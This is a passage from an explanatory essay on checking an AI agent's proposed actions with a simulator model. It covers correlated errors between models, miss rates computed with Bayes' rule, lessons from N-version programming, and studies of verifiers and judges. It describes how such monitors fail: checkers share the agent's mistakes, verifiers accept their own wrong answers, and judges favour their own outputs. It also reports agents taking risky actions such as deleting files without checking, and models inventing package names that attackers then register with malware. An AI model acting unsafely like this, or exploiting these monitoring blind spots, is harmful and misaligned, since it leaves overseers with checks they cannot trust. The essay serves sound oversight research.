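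Models were also poor at acting on what they could recognise. When asked directly whether a paragraph described a real concept, they often detected that it did not. When given a multiple-choice question based on the same paragraph, they were much less likely to choose a fifth option saying that the concept did not exist. Similarly, a simulator might be able to say, if asked, that nobody has looked at a table's rows, but still write ten rows when asked for the database's reply.

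Zhou and colleagues suspect that pretraining data is the cause. Versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B without instruction tuning agreed with the question writers about as often as the instruction-tuned versions did, so the answering model does not need post-training to show the effect. But instruction-tuned models wrote all the questions, so post-training may still have made the questions more predictable. Models from before ChatGPT, including one with 20 billion parameters, scored at or just above chance. The team takes this as a sign that newer training datasets have something in common, though the older models may have been worse at multiple-choice questions of any kind.

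The effect was weaker for fiction. On questions about details of imagined short stories, such as what kind of message a character found in a locket, agreement was 54% without a written story and 58% with one. The contents of a server probably resemble textbook knowledge more than the plot of a story, but nobody has tested this.

All of these models date from 2024 or before, and no one seems to have published a repeat with current ones, so the 54% and 86% figures may not hold today. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 79 newer models on a related question and found that models whose answers were more imaginative, within the limits of the task, tended to include less unsupported content. It did not measure whether two models made up the same things.

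### Repetition in open-ended writing

A larger study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), gave more than 70 models 100 ordinary requests that each have many good answers. It collected 50 answers to each request from every model, with settings that encourage variety, and compared them using embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts have a similarity of 1.

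When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between pairs of different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Family did not reliably predict similarity here either. DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model, which come from different companies, scored 0.82, and OpenAI's and Qwen's models tended to resemble even models outside their own families. Two Qwen models did, however, write the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

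Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models with similar training may offer little real diversity. They don't settle on a cause, but the possibilities they list include pretraining data, post-training and contamination with other models' output.

The similarity scores overstate the agreement. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same request will resemble each other even if they express different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, because they share a topic, a length and a style. They found that such pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for this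 baseline.

Counting how often answers share an idea comes closer than similarity scores to measuring whether models fill in the same details. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Among the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor, the share was 85.1%, so two random answers from that group would both use the river about 72% of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so most other topics would give lower figures.

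Neither study has a reliable sample of human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be no more repetitive than people are. This matters a good deal for worries about creativity, but less for a pre-action check, which depends on how often the simulator's guess differs from the agent's. If both make the same wrong guess, the check will miss the mistake, even if most people would have guessed the same thing.

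Telling the model to be original had a limited effect. The strongest rewordings, such as asking it to avoid whatever metaphor most language models would choose, cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

### Invented package names

The evidence closest to an agent's actions comes from programming. Programmers install ready-made software, called packages, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and researchers can identify these by looking up each name in the registry.

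In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming requests to each of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages it mentioned did not exist. Together the models invented 2,282 distinct package names, including 104 that all five invented.

For each pair of models, Churilov divided the number of names that both had invented by the number that at least one had invented. The average across the ten pairs was 0.219. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overlap, at 0.342, while the two Claude models had one of the lowest, at 0.176. If models invented the same names mainly because they belonged to the same family, the Claude pair should have been near the top.

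Two explanations in the paper fit the shared-data account. Tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name or by the name of one of its parts, and models from every developer learn from those tutorials. Models also extend naming patterns. Ember, a JavaScript framework, has internal modules with names such as "@ember/service", which look like separate packages, so models try to install them.

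The low overlap between the Claude models is hard to interpret because each model answered each request only once, and even a single model might not invent the same names on a second run. The study of 2024's models that Churilov set out to replicate tested this by rerunning 500 requests that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back in all ten runs in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%, so models repeat some invented names consistently but produce others by chance. In that study, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models, even though several of the models belonged to the same families.

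Agreement also depends on the kind of mistake. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) studied six models' mistakes in Rust, a programming language whose packages are called crates. Models often treated a part of Rust's standard library, such as "thread", as a separate crate. Of these confusions, 55% came from more than one model, and the average overlap between two models was about 0.44. For other invented names, the figures were 25% and 0.16. The exact numbers are doubtful, because the list of the most common inventions includes "trefcell" and "thashset", which look like ordinary Rust types with a stray "t" that the extraction software may have added. The difference is still large, and it makes sense, because models that learned from the same text can share a popular misunderstanding without sharing every random slip.

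The state that simulators fill in probably has the same mixture of different specifics and shared general features. Two simulators generating the rows of an accounts table would seldom produce the same ten people, but both could easily make every account belong to a person, and the approval depended on that. Counting identical names therefore misses some of the agreement that matters to a check.

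Suppose an agent proposes to install a package whose name it has invented, and a simulator has to predict the result. If the simulator is the same model, and that model produces the name on every run, it probably associates the name with a real package and will predict a successful installation. Switching to one of the other four models would be unlikely to help much with the 104 names that all five models invented. Switching is more likely to help with a name that only one model invents, because a different model does not produce that name and might predict an error.

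The simulator might also accept the name because believing a name already in the command is easier than inventing one, and Imgrund and colleagues found that simulators tend to predict success. But a model may recognise a name as false when it reads it, even if it sometimes writes that name itself. None of these studies asked a second model to predict the outcome of the installation, so we can't derive approval rates from their overlap figures.

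A wrong approval usually does little harm here, because the real registry returns an error and the agent can try something else. But an attacker may register the invented name first, with harmful code. The installation would then succeed, as the simulator had predicted, and the attacker's code would run on the machine. Churilov found that somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names within about six months, at least one with malware.

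## How much a simulated approval should count

A simulator's approval is evidence that an action is safe, but only to the extent that the simulator would have objected to a mistake. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's assumption is wrong before anyone checks it. The miss rate $m$ is the share of wrong assumptions that the check lets through, and the false alarm rate $f$ is the share of correct assumptions that it objects to. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the assumption is wrong after an approval:

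$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{approval}) = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The numerator is the share of all actions that are wrong and pass the check, and the denominator is the share of all actions that pass, whether right or wrong.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 100 of which rest on a wrong assumption ($p = 0.10$). The check objects to 5% of the 900 sound actions ($f = 0.05$) and approves the other 855. If it also approves 10 of the 100 wrong ones, 10 of its 865 approvals are mistakes, or about 1.2%. If it approves 80 of the wrong ones, 80 of its 935 approvals are mistakes, or about 8.6%.

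| Miss rate | Wrong among approved actions | Wrong among actions the check objects to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.2% | 67% |
| 0.80 | 8.6% | 31% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 10% |

These inputs are illustrative, and real values will vary with the agent and the task. The result depends heavily on the starting rate $p$. With a miss rate of 0.80, 0.8% of approved actions are wrong if $p$ is 1%, and 46% are wrong if $p$ is 50%.

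In the last row the approval carries no information, because the check approves 95% of wrong assumptions and 95% of correct ones. This happens whenever $m = 1 - f$. If $m$ is higher than that, an approval is evidence that the assumption is wrong. That could happen in practice, since simulators read the agent's remarks. A careful agent might mention that some accounts could belong to programs, which would give the simulator a reason to predict trouble that it wouldn't get from a careless agent who said nothing.

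In the middle row, an approval from the simulator lowers the chance of a mistake only from 10% to 8.6%, but an objection raises it to about 30%. A developer with such a simulator should take its objections seriously and mostly ignore its approvals.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same quantity to rate verifiers, which are models that judge whether an answer is correct. Its "verifier gain" is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the example above, the gain is 8.8 percentage points when the miss rate is 0.10, 1.4 points when it is 0.80, and zero when it is 0.95.

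### Miss rates and correlation

Studies of shared errors usually report a correlation instead of a miss rate. The two are easy to convert if the agent and the simulator are each wrong 10% of the time, and the simulator approves a wrong assumption exactly when it makes the same mistake. Both models are then wrong in a share $pm$ of cases, and the correlation between their errors is

$$\rho = \frac{pm - p^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{m - p}{1 - p}.$$

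A miss rate of 0.80 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.78 between the agent's errors and the simulator's. If the errors were independent, the correlation would be zero and the miss rate would be 0.10, the simulator's overall error rate.

The formula can also convert an error correlation into a miss rate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies that were judging which of two answers was better. At a 10% error rate, that corresponds to a miss rate of about 0.60, and with $f = 0.05$ about 6.6% of approved actions would be wrong. Judges compare finished texts, whereas simulators guess at unseen facts, so this only shows what such a correlation would mean for a check. The miss rate may be higher when the same model is both agent and simulator, because *Verification Mirage*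 (2026) found that verifiers accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers.

### Running the simulator again

A developer might run the simulator five times and allow the action only if all five runs approve it. The runs can differ because language models usually generate their output with some randomness. How much repeating the run helps depends on why a single run misses 80% of wrong assumptions.

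If each run of the simulator independently has an 80% chance of missing a given mistake, five runs will all miss it with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%. But if the simulator always shares the agent's error in 80% of cases and never shares it in the rest, five runs will still miss 80% of the mistakes, and so will 500. A developer who looks only at the miss rate of single runs cannot tell these two simulators apart.

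Most real simulators probably fall in between. Suppose the simulator always shares the error in 60% of cases and shares it on half of its runs in the other 40%. A single run still misses 80% of the errors. Five runs miss about 61%, and more runs can't bring the figure below 60%. Invented package names show a similar mixture of consistent and chance errors.

Requiring all five runs to approve also raises the false alarm rate, from 5% to about 23% if false alarms are independent. Letting the majority decide would avoid that, but it would miss more mistakes than a single run would. If five independent runs each miss 80% of mistakes, the majority approves 94% of them, because a majority vote makes the more likely answer even more likely.

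Statisticians summarise this kind of redundancy as an effective number of independent votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of votes and $\rho$ the average correlation between their errors. Bay and Yearick derived the same expression for repeated samples from a model, according to *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026). If the simulator gives the same verdict on every run, $\rho$ is 1 and any number of runs counts as one. In the mixed example, the correlation among runs on the agent's mistakes is 0.375, so five runs are worth two.

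Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families that were labelling how pairs of sentences relate. The nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Adding a retrained copy of a model may not help much. Hossain and colleagues added a second judge that differed from an existing one only in its training seed, which sets the random choices made during training, and the effective number rose by just 0.11. They caution that the effective number measures lost information and does not predict a vote's accuracy.

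Agreement between runs can give false confidence. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites Ding's result for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on hard science questions. Even when more than 80% of its repeated answers agreed, the model was wrong 48% of the time. The exact figure is uncertain because the data came from students' separate runs, with no record of the model version.

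Retrying after an objection also gives a mistake more chances to pass if the agent keeps its wrong assumption and only rewords the command. A simulator that misses the mistake 10% of the time, independently each round, would have a 41% chance of approving it at least once in five rounds. In practice, the rounds are unlikely to be fully independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors on eight answers to the same question, which makes the eight equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

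### Lessons from software written several times

Engineers studied shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the finished system compares the results. In the simplest arrangement, two programs monitor a system such as a nuclear reactor and either one can trigger a shutdown, so a dangerous event is missed only if both fail. A pre-action check has the same structure, since a harmful action goes ahead only if both the agent and the simulator are wrong.

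Early designs relied on the hope that programs written separately would also fail separately. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they generally would not. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input $x$, which measures how difficult that input is. Two programs written independently both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

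$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The squared mean is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. When difficulty varies, one program's failure suggests that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

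Programs written by teams that never communicate can still fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give an example with five possible inputs, one of which arises 99% of the time and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two such programs would both fail 0.00336% of the time, but in the example they both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. When one program fails, the other therefore also fails about 64% of the time.

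The same reasoning applies to a simulated check if $\theta(x)$ is the chance that a model makes the wrong assumption in situation $x$. Suppose that one situation in eight is a trap in which any model goes wrong 80% of the time, and that no model goes wrong in the others. Each model is then wrong in 10% of cases overall, but the simulator is wrong in 80% of the cases where the agent is wrong, a miss rate of 0.80 even if the two models come from different families. A badly named database column could be such a trap for every model, and replacing the simulator with an equally good one from another developer would not help.

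A different simulator helps if it finds different situations difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams develop by different methods, A and B:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is high when the same inputs are hard for both methods, and lower when different inputs are hard for each. Suppose only half of the agent's traps also catch the simulator, and the simulator has enough traps of its own to be wrong 10% of the time overall. The miss rate then falls from 0.80 to 0.40, and the share of approved actions that are wrong falls from 8.6% to 4.5%. If none of the traps overlapped, the covariance would be negative and the pair would do better than independent models. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation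 in data from one experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived.

Littlewood and colleagues point out that pairing a program with a very different but unreliable one can work worse than pairing two similar programs of good quality, because the unreliable one fails so often. Likewise, a weak simulator from an unrelated developer could miss more of the agent's mistakes than a strong one from the same family as the agent.

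### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the main experiment, which ran all 27 on a million more.

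Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Based on their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were natural. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. In a preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that the common faults appeared in programs from both universities, so separate teaching had not prevented programmers from making the same mistakes.

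Knight and Leveson rejected independence for this problem, but they did not conclude that multiple versions were useless. When they combined the programs in threes and let the majority decide, the groups were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs, according to Littlewood and colleagues. The results varied widely, and some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

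AI coding agents show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the specification to 23 models in five agent systems and had each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs had failures, and in 87 of them the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was using the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

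Majority voting among groups of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and the highest count from 10,469 to 419. But the 95th percentile only fell from 429 to 419. Voting removed mistakes that few programs made, but not those that many shared.

Mixing models provides only part of the benefit of independent failures. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five programs from one model achieved 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought, compared with 44% for programs from different models. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. The single-model groups were still more reliable, at 0.94 compared with 0.91, probably because stronger models supplied more of the programs that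 passed the initial screening.

### Knowledge the agent did not use

A check can be useful even if the simulator has the same prior as the agent. An agent may have learned that backup programs often have their own accounts, but not use that fact when it writes a delete command. Simulating the command requires the model to predict what happens next, and that prediction may draw on the fact.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found that models identified risky actions far more often than they avoided them. The researchers built 328 test cases from risky runs in ToolEmu, the simulated test environment. When the researchers described a risky action in general terms, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered, models identified the danger more than 98% of the time. When given the full record of the same action, models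 identified the danger 78.2% of the time on average. When they had to act in the same situation, they behaved safely in only 13.3% of cases.

Tang and colleagues then added a verifier that ran on the agent's own base model, along with a step that rewrote the record in general terms. GPT-4o's rate of safe behaviour rose from 9.1% to 72.3%. Safety instructions alone raised it to 53.6%, which means much of the improvement did not require a separate check. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, instructions raised the rate from 8.5% to only 26.8%, while the verifier raised it to 71.6%.

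This is good evidence that a second look by the same model can catch oversights. It is weaker evidence about hidden state, because the danger in these cases was usually apparent from the record. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025, a language model scored the results, and the verifier criticised actions without simulating them.

We can combine the two kinds of mistake in one miss rate. Suppose that 40% of an agent's wrong assumptions are oversights, of which a same-model simulator catches three-quarters, and the other 60% come from a gap in the shared prior, of which it catches none. The miss rate is then 0.70, and with the earlier values of $p$ and $f$, about 7.6% of approved actions are wrong. The check helps, but far less than a simulator with independent errors, which would leave 1.2% of approved actions wrong.

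Oversights may also become a smaller share of the mistakes as agents improve. Lu and colleagues found signs of self-checking in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They suggest this is why another round of self-checking added so little for the newer models. An agent that has thought through the consequences of a command will have corrected many of its oversights before the simulator runs, so the mistakes that remain will more often come from its prior.

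### When a check does harm

A weak check is better than no check if it uses few resources and nothing else changes. It does harm when its approval replaces a check of the real system, such as a query that lists the rows a command would delete. This can happen if a developer counts the simulation as the verification step, or if the agent treats a predicted reply as a real one.

Suppose a wrong action costs \$1,000 to repair, a simulation costs \$1, and a look at the real system always shows whether the action is wrong. As before, $p$ is 0.10 and $f$ is 0.05. The agent looks at the real system whenever the simulator rejects an action, and acts at once whenever the simulator approves it. The table gives the average cost per action for a cheap look, such as a short query, and for an expensive one, such as an hour of a specialist's time.

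| Policy | A look costs \$10 | A look costs \$90 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without checking | \$100 | \$100 |
| Simulate, with a miss rate of 0.80 | \$82 | \$87 |
| Simulate, with a miss rate of 0.10 | \$12 | \$23 |
| Always look at the real system | \$10 | \$90 |

With a miss rate of 0.80, simulating saves \$18 per action compared with not checking at all. But if the agent would otherwise run the \$10 query every time, relying on the simulator makes each action about eight times as expensive. Even the simulator with independent errors costs slightly more than the query, and it is far better than the alternatives only when a query is expensive.

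An agent that checks the real system only some of the time is a more realistic comparison. Suppose that without a simulator, it runs the \$10 query before a random share $r$ of its actions and takes the rest unchecked, at an average cost of $100 - 90r$ dollars. If the simulator's approval replaces these queries, the average cost is \$82, so the simulator raises the average cost when $r$ is more than about 20%. With a miss rate of 0.10, this threshold is about 97%.

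The approval formula also gives a rule for individual actions. After an approval, querying the real system is worthwhile if the query costs less than the chance of a mistake times the damage. Without a simulator, that limit is \$100 in this example. An approval with a miss rate of 0.80 lowers it only to about \$86, so the agent should still run almost any query it would have run without the simulator. With a miss rate of 0.10, the limit drops to about \$12, and the agent could reasonably skip all but the cheapest queries. If the damage were \$100,000 instead of \$1,000, though, the limit after that same approval would be about \$1,200.

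## What studies of judges and verifiers show about shared errors

The miss rates in the cost calculation, 0.10 and 0.80, were assumptions. Most of the evidence on what real miss rates might be comes from language models doing other tasks, such as answering exam questions, checking answers or choosing the better of two texts.

Studies of judges and verifiers have found three effects that are easy to confuse. Different models make the same mistakes (correlated errors), verifiers approve wrong answers (false acceptance), and judges rate their own output too highly (self-preference). Each can occur without the others. A verifier that approves everything has a false acceptance rate of 100% but no preference for its own work, and two models can fail the same exam questions without either grading the other.

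### Models that give the same wrong answer

Two good models agree on most exam questions simply because both are right, so plain agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure they call CAPA. It starts from the chance that two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities:

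$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_i p_1(o_i)\,p_2(o_i)$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, and $p_1(o_i)$ and $p_2(o_i)$ are the probabilities the two models give to option $o_i$. This is the formula for two models inventing the same detail, except that each model now has its own probabilities. The next step is to work out how often two unrelated models of the same ability would agree. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, and every question has $n$ options, the answer is

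$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}.$$

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both land on the same wrong option, assuming that their mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones. CAPA is the excess agreement as a share of the largest excess possible:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

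A $\kappa_p$ of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and a $\kappa_p$ of 1 means that they always give the same answer with full confidence. Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and each assigns the correct option a probability of 70% on average. Unrelated models with the same averages would agree 52% of the time. If these two agree 64% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.25.

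An older measure counted two models as agreeing whenever both were wrong, even if they gave different answers. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement, which suits a pre-action check better. In the accounts example, a simulator that predicted a permissions error would also have been wrong, but it would not have approved the command.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, since similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, as one would expect if post-training narrows the range of answers.

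Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions. The average pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, 349 models answered about 12,000 questions, most with ten options, and the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

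Part of the excess over random picking comes from the questions and would exist even if the models had nothing in common, because some wrong options tempt almost anyone, including people. Kim and colleagues estimated how much a shared developer, a shared base architecture and higher accuracy each add to the rate. The last row of the table combines the accuracy terms of their regression.

| What the two models have in common | Hugging Face | Helm |
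|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Model family matters more than accuracy on the Hugging Face leaderboard and much less than accuracy on Helm. Hugging Face lists many small models built from the same few open ones, which may be why architecture stands out there. On both leaderboards, the family effect is small compared with how often unrelated models make the same mistake. Two average models that shared neither a developer nor an architecture still chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time on Hugging Face, and two from different developers did so about 60% of the time on Helm.

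Models can also be related without their names showing it. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two models, so a developer who picked one to check the other would have believed they were unrelated.

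Newer models still share errors, at least in one specialised subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option looked plausible. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one was right.

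### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Shared mistakes do harm only if they lead the checker to approve an error, and studies of verifiers measure approval directly. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, including arithmetic word problems, Sudoku, logic puzzles and general knowledge. They compared verifiers by verifier gain, which is precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) minus the solver's accuracy. This gain predicts how much a system would improve if it kept drawing new answers until the verifier accepted one.

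The main comparison used 21 post-trained models. The gain from verification was smallest when a model checked its own answers, slightly larger when the verifier came from the same family as the solver, and largest when it came from another family. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted wrong answers from themselves and their families more often, and wrong answers from other families slightly less often.

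Lu and colleagues define model families narrowly. They count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families although Alibaba made both, and their "DeepSeek" family consists of Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained. Many of the cross-family pairs therefore share a developer or a base model. If a verifier works less well on models related to it, unrelated pairs might show larger gains than the study reports.

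The gain also depends on how much room the solver leaves for improvement. Take a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 60% of the time, about 82% of the answers the verifier accepts are correct, a gain of 22 points. If the solver is right 95% of the time, the same verifier yields a gain of only 3 points. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong solver, so its gain would be small even if it had no bias. The miss rate, which is the share of wrong answers a verifier accepts, does not have this limit, and it showed the same pattern. However, a strong model's few mistakes tend to be on hard questions, where any verifier might struggle.

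Lu and colleagues then compared models by similarity instead of family, using embeddings of the solutions that 12 of the models wrote for the same problems. This gave them 24 pairs within families and 108 across families. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Among the cross-family pairs, the gain fell as similarity rose. The results went in the same direction when the team instead measured similarity by the probability that the verifier would have produced the solver's text. A developer choosing a checker would therefore learn more by comparing two models' answers to sample questions than by looking up who made the models.

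Training Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models to reason made them worse at self-checking by this measure. They solved more problems, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from verifying their own work. They became better at verifying answers from other model families. However, these models were not trained to verify. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models check their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task, so poor self-checking is not a fixed property of language models.

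The gains also depended on the kind of task. They were largest for puzzles and mathematics problems and smaller for questions about facts. Checking a finished Sudoku grid takes a few simple comparisons, while filling one in takes search. Verifying a claim about chemistry, however, takes roughly the same knowledge as answering the question, so a verifier that lacks the fact has no advantage over the solver. Guessing at hidden state is far more like answering these factual questions than like solving Sudoku.

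Goel and colleagues found the same link between similarity and approval on harder questions. They gave 39 models more than 8,000 exam questions without the answer options, and nine judge models marked each reply right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the replies from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

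The correlation between CAPA and the marks a model received averaged 0.84 across all judges. Much of that reflects ability, since better models should get better marks. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were mostly weaker for the larger judges. Goel and colleagues note that these results don't establish causation, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also changing how capable it is.

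### The same question asked twice

*Verification Mirage* comes closest to separating a verifier's general leniency from the effect of its similarity to the solver. It used questions about medical scans to test six small open models that read images. As verifiers, the models accepted 71% of wrong answers overall. Each then assessed wrong answers from all six models, with the source hidden. After the analysis adjusted for each verifier's general leniency and for how hard each wrong answer was to detect, all six were still more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models, with odds ratios between 2.32 and 8.53.

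If a verifier accepts 60% of comparable mistakes by other models, for example, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts about 78% of its own mistakes, and an odds ratio of 8.53 means it accepts about 93%.

The paper also tested an obvious explanation, that the verifier goes along with the answer it is shown. The researchers hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the question again from the scan alone. In 79% of cases, it made the same mistake or a compatible one. Hiding the answer removes its influence, but the model still reads the scan in the same way.

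This is the closest the verifier studies come to testing a simulator that receives the agent's command without the agent's reasoning. Such a simulator has to form its own view of the situation, and here the second view usually matched the first. The comparison has limits. These models have only about four to eight billion parameters, and medical images are a weak spot for them (they accepted fewer wrong answers on general images). The image also contained the evidence that would have corrected the mistake, while a simulator guessing at database rows has no such evidence.

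Repeated checking did not correct most of the mistakes either. When the models used their own verdicts as feedback over five rounds, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong and accepted, and no more than 6% ended up corrected.

### Judges that prefer their own writing

People who warn against using one model to check itself most often mention self-preference. Much of the later work on it builds on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles and then judged the summaries. Each judge compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, in both orders and without labels. The judges rated their own summaries higher than the other judges did.

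The models could also recognise their own writing to some degree, GPT-4 with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, the models' preference for those summaries also increased. On one of the two sets of articles, swapping the labels made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 prefer whichever summary had their name on it. Panickssery and colleagues suggested that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that a correlation could not prove it.

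*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) suggests another explanation, which is that judges may favour text they would have been likely to write themselves, whoever wrote it. If so, a judge should also favour text from related models, because they are likely to write similar text.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested how far the favouritism extends. They trained one copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, and another on 30,000 written by Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two larger models then judged contests between these "students". The leakage score is the win rate a judge gives its own student, minus the average of both judges' win rates for that student, divided by that average. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's score is 10/50, or 20%.

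| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

The bias shrinks quickly as the models become less closely related, which suggests that a shared brand name matters less than a shared version or training lineage. The result also depends on which models are the judges, and the score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Since the score compares the two judges, a score near zero could mean that neither was biased or that both had the same bias.

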